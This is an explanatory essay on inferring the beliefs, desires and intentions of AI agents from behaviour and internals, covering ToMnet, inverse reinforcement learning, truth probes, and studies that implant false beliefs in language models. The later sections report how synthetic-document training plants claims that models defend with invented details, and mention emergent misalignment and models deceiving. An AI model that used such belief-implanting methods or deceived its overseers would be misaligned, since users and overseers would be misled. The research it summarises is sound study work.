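How close to the best possible policy must an agent come? *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) starts from a strict definition, on which an agent with perfect knowledge intends an outcome only if it makes that outcome as likely as possible from every state. Our agent would fail this test because it doesn't always put the onion in the pot when it can. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow for imperfect agents with an "intention quotient", which places the agent between the worst and best policies for reaching the outcome:

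(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

They call the denominator of this fraction the scope of agency. If it is small, the outcome hardly depends on what the agent does, so they draw no conclusion about its intentions. In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck blocks its view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so the collision alone proved little about its intentions. They then varied the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Across 21 scenarios the scope rose to 0.50 and the quotient to 0.84, which they count as evidence that the car was acting to hit the pedestrian. But the method requires an accurate model of the surroundings and the agent's policy, which observers of an opaque agent lack.

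A further problem is that the random agent in Overcooked had high expected intention probabilities, because it occasionally got into positions from which random actions were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. For example, if it is holding soup, cannot leave the service counter, and has a one-in-five chance of delivering the soup at each step, it will deliver it within ten steps 89% of the time. The formula puts no limit on the number of steps, so it gives the agent an intention value of 1.

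The random agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in such positions, so an observer who looks at both measures will not conclude that it is cooking on purpose. But an observer who asks what it intends at one of those moments will be told that it intends to serve soup. The intention quotient may not help here. The agent could have avoided delivering the soup by never interacting, so its scope of agency is large, and its quotient is high because it nearly always delivers in the end.

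A better comparison is with chance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores an agent by how much better one can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. A random agent therefore gets no credit for deliveries it makes by luck. An agent that reliably avoids the goal can also score well, but the paper suggests making such scores negative.

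None of these comparisons directly tests whether an agent sticks to its goal when something distracts it. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, treat this persistence as one of five features of intentional action, all defined from observable behaviour. They measure it by how much a distraction lowered the probability of the action the agent still took. If an agent normally heads for the pot with probability 0.5, but with probability only 0.125 when there is an onion on the counter, heading for the pot despite the onion counts as log₂(0.5 / 0.125) = 2 bits of resistance.

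A random agent rightly scores zero on this feature, because distractions make no difference to it. But an agent so single-minded that nothing distracts it also scores zero. Pandžić and colleagues do not rely on any of the five features alone. Another feature, how well past actions predict the next one, could tell these two agents apart.

Observers who can change the kitchen can test the agent's intentions more directly by getting in its way. Recorded episodes contain only the obstacles that happened to arise, but these observers could block the usual route to the pot while the agent is carrying an onion, or put something tempting nearby. If the agent repeatedly finds another way round and still puts the onion in the pot, its success is much harder to attribute to luck or an easy kitchen.

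## How far does behaviour reveal what an agent believes and wants?

Researchers can use a policy graph to test only the desires that someone has listed. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid needing a list by training a neural network, ToMnet, to learn from the behaviour of many different agents how to predict new ones.

People can understand a friend without knowing what the friend's neurons are doing. Rabinowitz and colleagues hoped that a trained observer could eventually help people understand artificial agents in a similar way, by turning the agents' behaviour into a form that is easier to follow.

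### An observer in three parts

ToMnet consists of three smaller networks:

- The character net reads recordings of an agent's past episodes and turns each into a list of numbers. The sum of these lists describes what is stable about the agent, such as which object it prefers.
- The mental-state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the character summary, and produces numbers that describe the agent's present state.
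- The prediction net takes both summaries and the current situation. It gives probabilities for the agent's next action and for the object it will end up taking, and estimates which squares it will visit.

Nobody tells ToMnet what the numbers should mean. Training adjusts all three networks together so that the predictions become more accurate.

The agents moved around mazes that were 11 by 11 squares and contained four coloured objects. Every agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects and received a small penalty for each step. After seeing one of an agent's past episodes, ToMnet could predict roughly what that agent would do in a new maze.

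The researchers then made the penalty for walking fifty times as large for a fifth of the agents, so these agents usually took the nearest object. When an agent had gone a long way to reach an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze. When an agent had taken the nearest object, which happened to be green, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take something nearby. People reason the same way about the student and the food trucks, where the detour is informative because it takes effort.

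Other agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and could see only part of the maze or none of it. ToMnet learned from 120 of them and made predictions about 120 others. It also found that the agents that could see but had no memory fell into two groups, one exploring clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The researchers had not known about this pattern, and an observer who started from a list of likely desires would probably have missed it.

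But people still have to interpret ToMnet's summaries, and summaries they can't understand do little to make an opaque agent easier to follow. With the simplest agents, the researchers could read an agent's favourite object off a plot of two numbers. The harder agents needed eight numbers, and the researchers could see little structure in them until they penalised the network for storing more information than it needed.

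### Sally and Anne in a maze

Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a false-belief task in a maze with four objects. An agent that liked blue objects had to reach a star first, and it walked past a blue object on the way. When it stepped on the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, while ToMnet could see the whole maze.

The agent became much less likely to turn back to where the blue object had been if it saw the swap, but turned back as though nothing had changed if the swap happened out of sight. ToMnet predicted both patterns, although it slightly overestimated the effect of distant swaps. Its predictions followed much the same pattern even when it was trained without swaps.

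The researchers conclude that an implicit understanding of false beliefs can arise just from watching competent agents. A simpler explanation is that ToMnet had learned that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next move. That rule would let ToMnet pass the test without representing what the agent believes, much as a child can pass the two-box test without understanding Maxi's belief.

However, ToMnet must have learned a bit more than one fixed distance. It used the past behaviour of agents with different fields of view to infer roughly how far each could see. It also predicted that agents would correct their course later, after an unseen swap.

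None of this produced an explicit description of what an agent believed. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from behaviour alone. It correctly predicted that agents with a narrower field of view would report more false beliefs. The reports came from the same memory that guided the agents' actions but did not influence those actions, so an agent might have reported one belief and acted on another. Training ToMnet this way also required the agents' reports, which observers of an opaque agent usually don't have. The researchers expect that the method will not scale in this form.

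### Separate places for beliefs and desires

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) addressed another weakness of ToMnet. ToMnet's numbers may mix beliefs with desires, so nobody can change one alone and see the effect. The paper's model has separate sets of outputs for desires and beliefs. It has to use these outputs and the path so far to predict where someone is going.

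They tested it on simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat and places to attend class. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and a belief about whether each place is open. Every place is open, so any belief that one is closed is false. The model infers such beliefs by comparing long-term habits with recent ones. If someone who usually eats at a certain café has not been there lately, they may think it has closed.

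The model identified the right destination 36% of the time when given half of a pedestrian's path, and 56% when given the whole path. It did about as well with pedestrians it had not encountered before. A Bayesian method with a built-in account of how the pedestrians choose their routes reached 93% on whole paths, so a whole path revealed much about the destination to an observer that knew how those choices were made.

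Changing the desires worked well. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's inferred preferences with a preference for one category, such as food, the pedestrian became about 34 percentage points more likely, on average, to go to a place in that category.

Changing the beliefs had much less effect. When the researchers marked a pedestrian's actual destination as believed closed, its predicted probability fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulation walks to a place they believe is closed.

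The model was also poor at finding false beliefs. It scored 33% on a measure that combines how many it found with how often it was right when it reported one. Removing beliefs from the model changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point. Attributing beliefs may have contributed so little in this experiment partly because false beliefs were rare, with at most five of the 24 places believed closed. The model found false beliefs more easily when they were more common.

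In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) put readable beliefs inside the agent instead of in an observer. One layer of the agent's network is trained to output beliefs, such as whether a door is locked. The rest of the network chooses an action using this layer and a second store of other information. The agent could learn to copy the same facts into the second store and ignore the readable layer, so training penalises statistical overlap between the two.

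This is closer to the belief store of a BDI agent, because the agent uses its stated belief to choose an action. In a simple game with a hidden target, cooperating agents scored 1.89 without readable beliefs, 2.21 with them, and 2.76 when they were also rewarded for predicting one another's beliefs. These preliminary results show that an agent can have readable beliefs and still play well. The researchers did not test whether the beliefs helped anyone follow the agent's decisions. The method also cannot be used on an agent that someone else has already trained.

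### How well do people do?

ToMnet's makers did not compare it with human observers. *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans* (Nguyen and Gonzalez, 2021) describes a model observer that was meant to be as limited as a person. It stores each situation it has seen with the action and the outcome. It retrieves recent and frequent memories more easily, so they count for more in its predictions.

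They compared the model with 198 people recruited online, who watched an agent in 20 mazes and then predicted its first move and the object it would take in six new mazes. The people and the model did not differ significantly at any level of difficulty, though this doesn't show that they reason in the same way.

Neither was very accurate. The model predicted the right object 60% of the time in easy mazes and 35% of the time in hard ones, where the best object was at least four steps further away than a poor one. Guessing would give 25%. Participants also answered questions about false beliefs, other people's perspectives and what one person thinks another thinks. Those who did better on these questions were not detectably better at predicting the agent.

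The wrong predictions were partly due to the agents, which sometimes chose a nearby object over one they valued more. An observer who had correctly identified an agent's favourite would then predict its choice incorrectly.

The model made a different mistake with agents that moved at random. In a version of the Sally–Anne test, these agents often failed to return to where the blue object had been, even when it had moved while they could not see it. The model treated them as if they had seen the move, and so attributed a belief to agents whose behaviour had no purpose.

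### Apples or pears?

Different beliefs and desires can produce exactly the same behaviour, so even a better observer could not always tell them apart. Suppose that an agent faces two doors, with apples behind one and pears behind the other, and goes left. It may want apples and think the apples are there, or it may want pears and think the pears are there. Both explanations make the left door equally likely, so under Bayes' rule the choice does not change the odds between them, even if the agent repeats it a thousand times.

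We can separate the two explanations by telling the agent where the apples are:

| What we suppose about the agent | No message | Told that the apples are on the right | Told that the apples are on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants apples, thinks they are on the left | Left | Right | Left |
| Wants pears, thinks they are on the left | Left | Left | Right |
| Always goes left | Left | Left | Left |

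Either message alone separates the apple-lover from the pear-lover, since the agent can also work out where the pears are. We need both messages to rule out an agent that always goes left. The test assumes that the agent understands and believes what we tell it. If it can't receive messages, we could open the doors and let it look.

Suppose that the agent goes to the pears after every message. It might want pears, or it might hate them and always choose the option it likes least. It would go to the pears every time in either case, so we can't use messages about the fruit to find out which is true.

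### When the agent may be irrational

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what rewards would make an agent's behaviour sensible. This requires an assumption about how well the agent chooses. Early methods assumed that it chooses as well as possible. Later methods often assume that it is noisily rational, meaning it chooses an option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of the option's value.

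Under that assumption, an agent's mistakes help us work out how strong its preferences are. If it always chose pears, we would know only that it preferred them. If it chooses pears 90% of the time, we can calculate that pears are worth ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 units more to it than apples. If it chooses them 60% of the time, the difference is only about 0.4. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues more generally that people's departures from rationality carry extra information about what they want, if we model them correctly. Wrongly assuming that people are rational can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour and keeping our initial guess. In our example, the agent may choose apples 40% of the time because the door to the pears often sticks, in which case the calculation underestimates how much it prefers pears.

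Researchers would therefore like to infer the agent's desires and its irrationality together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone does not allow this. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill and bias. Together these produce the policy π:

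p(R) = π

Observers see only an agent's policy, meaning what it does in each situation. For any reward function, there is a planner (a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy) that produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy regardless. This is true even if observers know exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it for longer or in more places cannot show which reward function it has.

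An assistant that acted on the wrong reward function could do great damage. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. For our fruit agent, these explanations all turn out to be simple:

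- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever it wants.
- In each situation it wants to do exactly what it does, and it always does what it most wants at that moment.
- In each situation it wants to avoid exactly what it does, and it always does what it least wants.

Each needs little more than a program for the behaviour itself and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than these. It also has a mirror image, in which one reverses both the reward and the planner. The two reversals cancel out:

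(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The mirror image takes only slightly more code, but it attributes the opposite desires to the agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations of human behaviour are much more complex than silly ones, because they have to specify which behaviour is a mistake. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for products. A sensible explanation has to treat this as a bias and include its strength for each product, such as chocolate or wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

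This part of the argument is a conjecture and is open to challenge. A sensible explanation may be complex, but so is human behaviour. If brains produce behaviour by combining something like desires with something like a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both. Physicists face a similar problem, because one could put the whole history of the universe into its "initial conditions" and have laws that do nothing, but they still manage to separate the two.

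The mirror image is harder to dismiss, because whether its program is slightly longer or shorter depends on the programming language. Even a small difference in length matters. On a standard way of weighing programs by simplicity, each extra bit halves the probability, so ten extra bits would make the mirror image about a thousand times less likely. But in a language with a built-in command for choosing the worst option, the pear-hater might have the shorter program.

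People infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they did not learn from observation alone. Dennett makes such an assumption in the first step of his recipe, which is to treat the system as a rational agent. This excludes the pear-hater, but it sometimes leads us to mistake an agent's errors for its desires.

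With an AI agent, we may also know how its developers trained it. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so it would be strange if this training produced the mirror image, an agent that reliably does what it least wants. This is a good reason to reject the mirror image, but it comes from knowing how the agent was trained, not from watching what it does.

All of these explanations predict the same behaviour by construction, so someone who only wants to anticipate an agent doesn't need to choose between them as long as the agent stays as it is. The choice matters if somebody changes the agent. If its developers make it better at getting what it wants, an agent that wants pears should carry on choosing them, while one that hates pears and has been choosing badly should switch to apples. The choice also matters to anyone who wants to help the owner by correcting the agent's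 mistakes, since they have to know which of its actions are mistakes.

### Predicting decisions in a changed environment

Even if we assume that an agent is rational and know what it wants, we may not know enough about its beliefs to predict what it will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out exactly how much past behaviour tells us in that case. They make these assumptions:

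- The agent behaves as if it had a model of what causes what in its environment.
- It chooses whatever this model implies is best on average.
- Observers can see how well each outcome satisfies the agent's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The agent is "grounded", which means that its model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where observers have watched it.

They call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Observers can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better according to *every* model the agent could have, given what they have seen.

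Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, to make as many patients as possible recover. There are five equally common types of patient. Types 1 and 4 have good blood pressure, and the others do not. The AI has learned correctly who recovers:

| Patient type | Good blood pressure? | Recovers with A? | Recovers with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
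| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so the AI prefers B. Suppose hospitals start using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

We can't tell from the AI's past behaviour whether it will choose A or B. The new drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4. But the AI has never seen types 2, 3 and 5 with good blood pressure, so it could believe almost anything about them. If it believes that types 3 and 5 would now recover with B and that none of the three would recover with A, it expects B to cure 80% and A to cure 20%. If it believes that all three would recover with A and none with B, it expects A to cure 80% and B to cure 40%. Both sets of beliefs fit everything it has done so far, but they lead to opposite decisions.

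Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good, B cures everyone and A cures half. This gives B an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 across all patients. The other 60% could raise or lower that advantage by as much as 0.6. The AI may therefore believe that B's overall advantage is anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Since this range includes negative numbers, we cannot rule out that it will choose A.

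For a case like this one, where treatment does not affect blood pressure, Bellot and colleagues' first theorem comes down to a simple condition. Let q be the share of patients who already had good blood pressure, and let g be the difference between the two treatments' cure rates among them. We can rule out the worse treatment if, and only if,

q × g > 1 − q

In the example, g is 0.5, so q has to be above two thirds. If 80% of patients had started with good blood pressure, B's known advantage would be 0.4 and the other patients could reduce it by at most 0.2, so the AI would have to prefer B whatever it believed about them. Observers can therefore make firm predictions when the new environment mostly contains situations the agent has already dealt with, and one decision was clearly better in them.

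Suppose the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, but observers don't know what the change is. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers then can't rule out any decision, however much of the AI's past behaviour they have seen, because the AI might have interpreted the change in a way that makes either treatment look completely useless.

Some information about the new environment can help. For example, observers and the AI might both know that 90% of the new patients have the blood pressure that only 40% had before. That is still not enough for a prediction here, but it limits how much worse than A the AI could believe B to be.

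Observers could infer less in most real cases than these results suggest. The results assume that we already know the agent's desires, which are half of what we have to find out in the apple-and-pear problem. If the AI pursues its own measure of health and we know nothing about how that measure relates to recovery, we again can infer nothing from its past behaviour about its choices in the new environment. If we know that its measure indicates health in at least 90% of the patients who recover, we can set some limits, but they are wider than before. The limits also widen if the AI's model is only approximately right or if the AI ignores small differences between treatments.

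However, the theorems describe what observers can guarantee. In the example, an observer might reasonably expect the AI to keep choosing B, because many of its possible beliefs favour B. Bellot and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these beliefs, but an observer with good grounds for doing so could make useful forecasts without proof, as people usually do when they predict each other.

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour can reveal if an agent considers its own decisions fair. They call a decision fair to someone if the agent believes it would have turned out equally well for that person had they belonged to another group, such as a different race or gender. They prove that behaviour in the observed environment is always compatible with the agent believing that its decision is fair, and also with the agent believing that the person's outcome would have been very different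 in another group. They can set limits that depend on the data for one definition of harm, which compares what happened with what would have happened under another decision.

### What more access adds

Observing an agent in more settings narrows down what it might believe. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing it in several environments, some of which already contain part of the coming change, gives tighter limits than observing it in one. But the settings have to differ in the right way. We would learn nothing new about the second drug from observing the agent in a hundred more hospitals with the same mix of patients.

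Observers who can intervene can create the right setting instead of waiting for it to occur. In the medical example, they could simulate patients who take the second drug and see which treatment the AI chooses.

 

To find out why it chooses that treatment, they could tell it that patients of types 2, 3 and 5 with good blood pressure all recover with A and none recover with B. An AI that wants recoveries and believes this should expect A to cure 80% of patients and B to cure 40%, so it should choose A. If it still chooses B, either it does not believe the message or it wants something other than recoveries.

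Access to an agent's internals can help in ways that observing its behaviour can't. *Learning human preferences* uses the term "black-box" for knowledge of what an agent would do in all circumstances, which is the most that observation could provide. Someone who can also read the agent's program can check whether it compares outcomes before it acts or follows a fixed rule such as "always go left".

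Reading an agent's program doesn't automatically reveal which parts of it are beliefs and which are desires. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggested that even a perfect model of a human brain might not help without a way to get from a snapshot of the brain to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. If a program gives each fruit a number and picks the fruit with the highest, we would naturally say the number measures how much the agent wants the fruit. But somebody could insist that it measures dislike and that the agent picks what it dislikes most, and we couldn't prove them wrong from the code.

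Beliefs are easier to check, because they have to correspond to something in the world. If engineers think an internal state stores where the pears are, they can test whether it changes when the pears are moved in view of the agent and stays the same when they are moved while the agent can't see them. They can then alter the state directly and see whether the agent goes to the other door. Researchers have tried similar tests on language models, whose internal states are much harder to label.

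## Do language models have beliefs and desires that can be attributed to them?

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, so they also disagree about whether a language model can have one. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether a model relies on a claim in other tasks and maintains it when challenged. Some states of language models pass these tests and work much like beliefs. But models also assert many things without any such state, and the evidence that they have desires is weaker.

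Unlike an agent in Overcooked, which cannot tell anyone what it believes is in the pot, a language model will answer any question about what it thinks. But it will answer just as fluently in the role of Charles Darwin if someone asks it to, so its answers are hard to interpret.

### What different philosophers require

*AI Wellbeing* bases its case on language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files for the agent's observations, goals and plans. Its main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are all language agents. Each agent records its observations in English, and the language model uses the most important ones to plan the next day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and included their answers in its plans.

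Dispositionalists would say that this agent wants a party, because to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, would agree because the desire makes sense of what the agent does. Without it, the agent's conversations with different residents over the day would have little in common. Representationalists also require an internal state that has a meaning and helps cause the behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* argues that the sentence about the party in the agent's files is such a state.

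But like the coffee robot, the language model that reads the sentence might act for some other reason. The argument also depends on files that a plain chatbot may not have. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider the model by itself. They argue that language models meet key conditions that several philosophical theories set for representing the world, but they leave open whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

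Other philosophers include conscious experience in their accounts of belief or desire. Eric Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so an unconscious agent with all the other dispositions would be a borderline case. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so an agent that cannot feel pleasure has no desires. *AI Wellbeing* replies that a person could act purely from duty, without pleasure, and still have wanted to do it. It adds that if aliens contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. The alien example isn't decisive, since a sceptic could say that we would be assuming they were conscious because they behaved so much like us.

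Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires. They take no position on whether models are conscious or intelligent. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, denies that ChatGPT has emotions or typical beliefs and desires. But a state could guide what a model does even if it lacked much of what goes with a human belief, such as feeling sure or minding being wrong.

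Interpretationism can seem to make agency depend on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find Dennett's version unsatisfactory for this reason, and asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent. Economists and historians have such reasons for regarding people as agents. List notes that if they stopped talking about goals and choices, they would have to explain human behaviour much as physicists explain the diffusion of heat. By the same test, beliefs and desires would have to explain something about a language model that simpler accounts do not.

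### What would count as a belief inside a model?

People can be paid in a way that encourages them to reveal how confident they are in a statement. Someone gives the probability x that the statement is true, then receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person who is 70% sure expects to earn 79 cents by answering 70%, but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain, so it pays to be honest. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it.

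They also thought that interpreters had too little behaviour to work with, because models did not plan far ahead. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, so this is no longer true. But their other reason for looking inside models still holds. Engineers can read every number in a model, change any of them, and run the model again from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a person.

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of calculation and produces a probability for every possible next word. The numbers calculated in these layers are called activations. A probe is a small, separate program that predicts something about the model's state, using some of these activations but not the text.

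To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on several hundred statements that they know to be true and as many that they know to be false. They record the activations h at the end of each one. They then look for weights w and a constant b such that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. (To get w·h, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.) Finally, they try the probe on statements that they did not use to build it.

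A probe can do well on this test without having found a belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were very accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none of their statements contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about as good as guessing. Perhaps the probes had detected how well the words go together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do with or without a "not".

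Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | For settled facts, "true" and "believed by most Westerners" nearly coincide |
| Coherence | A statement and its negation get opposite values, and paraphrases get the same one | "Believed by most Westerners" is roughly coherent too |
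| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works for cities, numbers and plants | There is some evidence that models mark truth differently even for closely related kinds of statement |
| Use | The model relies on the state in deciding what to output | Nobody fully understands how a model decides |

A belief differs from a mere correlation in that the agent uses it. Suppose the coffee robot wrote "Ann is out" in a log that no other part of its program reads. The log could match the facts perfectly without affecting where the robot goes. Similarly, a probe may pick up information that the model contains but never uses.

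To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the model's output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers could shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

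Such results are harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change a model's internal representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". But how a model acts on a belief depends on its goals. A deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but would use them to mislead us.

### Baking a cake at 450°F

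Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a model a belief themselves, because they then know what to look for. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

They tried three ways of doing this. The simplest was to put the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Another was to edit the parts of the network that link a subject to a fact. The most laborious was to train the model further on 40,000 machine-generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages.

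The researchers tested whether the model used the claim about the temperature for cakes in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. They also tested whether the model would stand by the claim. They told it that its training had included something false and asked what it actually believed, had it look for errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

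Editing the network did poorly throughout. Prompting and training on documents both produced models that applied the claims to related tasks. But the prompted models often dropped a claim under pressure, while the models trained on documents mostly defended it. Some of the latter tried to convince their opponent by citing fictional details from the documents. Giving a different model more time to reason made almost no difference. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

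The models held the most absurd claims less firmly. One model had learned from its documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. It used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as the error. An observer who assumes the model believes the law would correctly predict how it solves physics problems, but not how it responds when asked to find the error.

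An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the corresponding real facts as false, both for the prompted models and for the ones trained on documents. But only the models trained on documents reliably stood by the claims, a difference the probe alone would not have revealed.

Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They built each probe to separate the false from the true on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. For models trained on documents, the probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. They warn that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. For example, the documents contained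 more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference.

Training a model separately for each claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever claim appears in a marked part of its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where the claim came from. On simple questions about claims not seen in training, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on documents about 100 claims and 86% after 10,000 claims. The new model still abandoned claims more easily when challenged than models trained on one claim each.

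They also used a tool that translates the model's activations into the words they point towards. When the original model received a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often than when it received no claim. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely as when a model recalls a real fact. This counts against the idea that the trained model internally rejects the claim while answering as if it were true, though it doesn't prove that the model believes the claim.

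Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on a claim without citing the prompt. Its scores rose on most tests. They acknowledge that this reward makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning its source. Anyone who attributes beliefs to a commercial chatbot faces a similar problem, since its developers may have rewarded it for sounding as if it believed certain things.

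### Playing Darwin

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare a language model to an accomplished actor. An actor can play a gangster who betrays his friends, but we can't infer from this what the actor wants or how the actor will behave after the show. They also question whether a model can "pretend", as some researchers say. Someone who pretends keeps their own identity separate from the one they assume, but a model that can take on any number of roles may not have an identity of its own.

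We could reply by attributing the beliefs to the character. If a model is playing Darwin in 1882, an observer who knows what Darwin thought can predict many of its answers, at least while it stays in the role. This may be all a user needs. But the observer also has to know when the role will end and which beliefs, if any, will persist afterwards.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would probably have accepted, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They then scored these statements with truth probes, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

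They also wrote each claim into the conversation as though the model had just made it, then asked the model whether it was sure, given that many experts disagree. In a separate test, they checked whether the model relied on the claim when answering a related question.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. In the first, the model learned from 300 answers written in the voice of a historical character. In the second, called character training, it learned from answers based on a short description of the character's outlook and from the character's reflections on itself. The third replaced the historical character with "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways.

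| Training | Change in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the character's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the other two, because its probe score is for false claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them. The other two rows are for the same kind of claims, and their results differ greatly. The model that had imitated a character's answers identified itself as that character 98% of the time, but abandoned most of the character's false beliefs as soon as someone questioned them.

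Simply prompting a model to play a character also changed its statements much more than its probe scores. Still, for all 15 characters, the scores fell less for false claims the character would have accepted than for false claims it would have rejected.

These results suggest that comparing a model to an actor works well for a prompted role but less well for a deeply trained character. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something close to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in a text. That would not explain why some models defended the claims much more often than others.

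### What would a language model want?

If a person wrote what a chatbot writes, we would assume that they wanted to be helpful and believed what they wrote. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether the same is true of language models and, if so, which actions they are performing and why. A model that tells you how to bake a cake may want to help you, to play an assistant who helps you, or to produce the text most likely to come next, and each of these desires would lead it to write the same recipe.

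One way to test whether language models have desires is to let them choose. Daily Nous (2025), a news site for philosophers, quotes a report by Anthropic on its Claude 4 models. Across several kinds of experiment, Claude avoided tasks that could contribute to harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations. This behavior is better evidence of desires than a model's statement that it enjoys philosophy.

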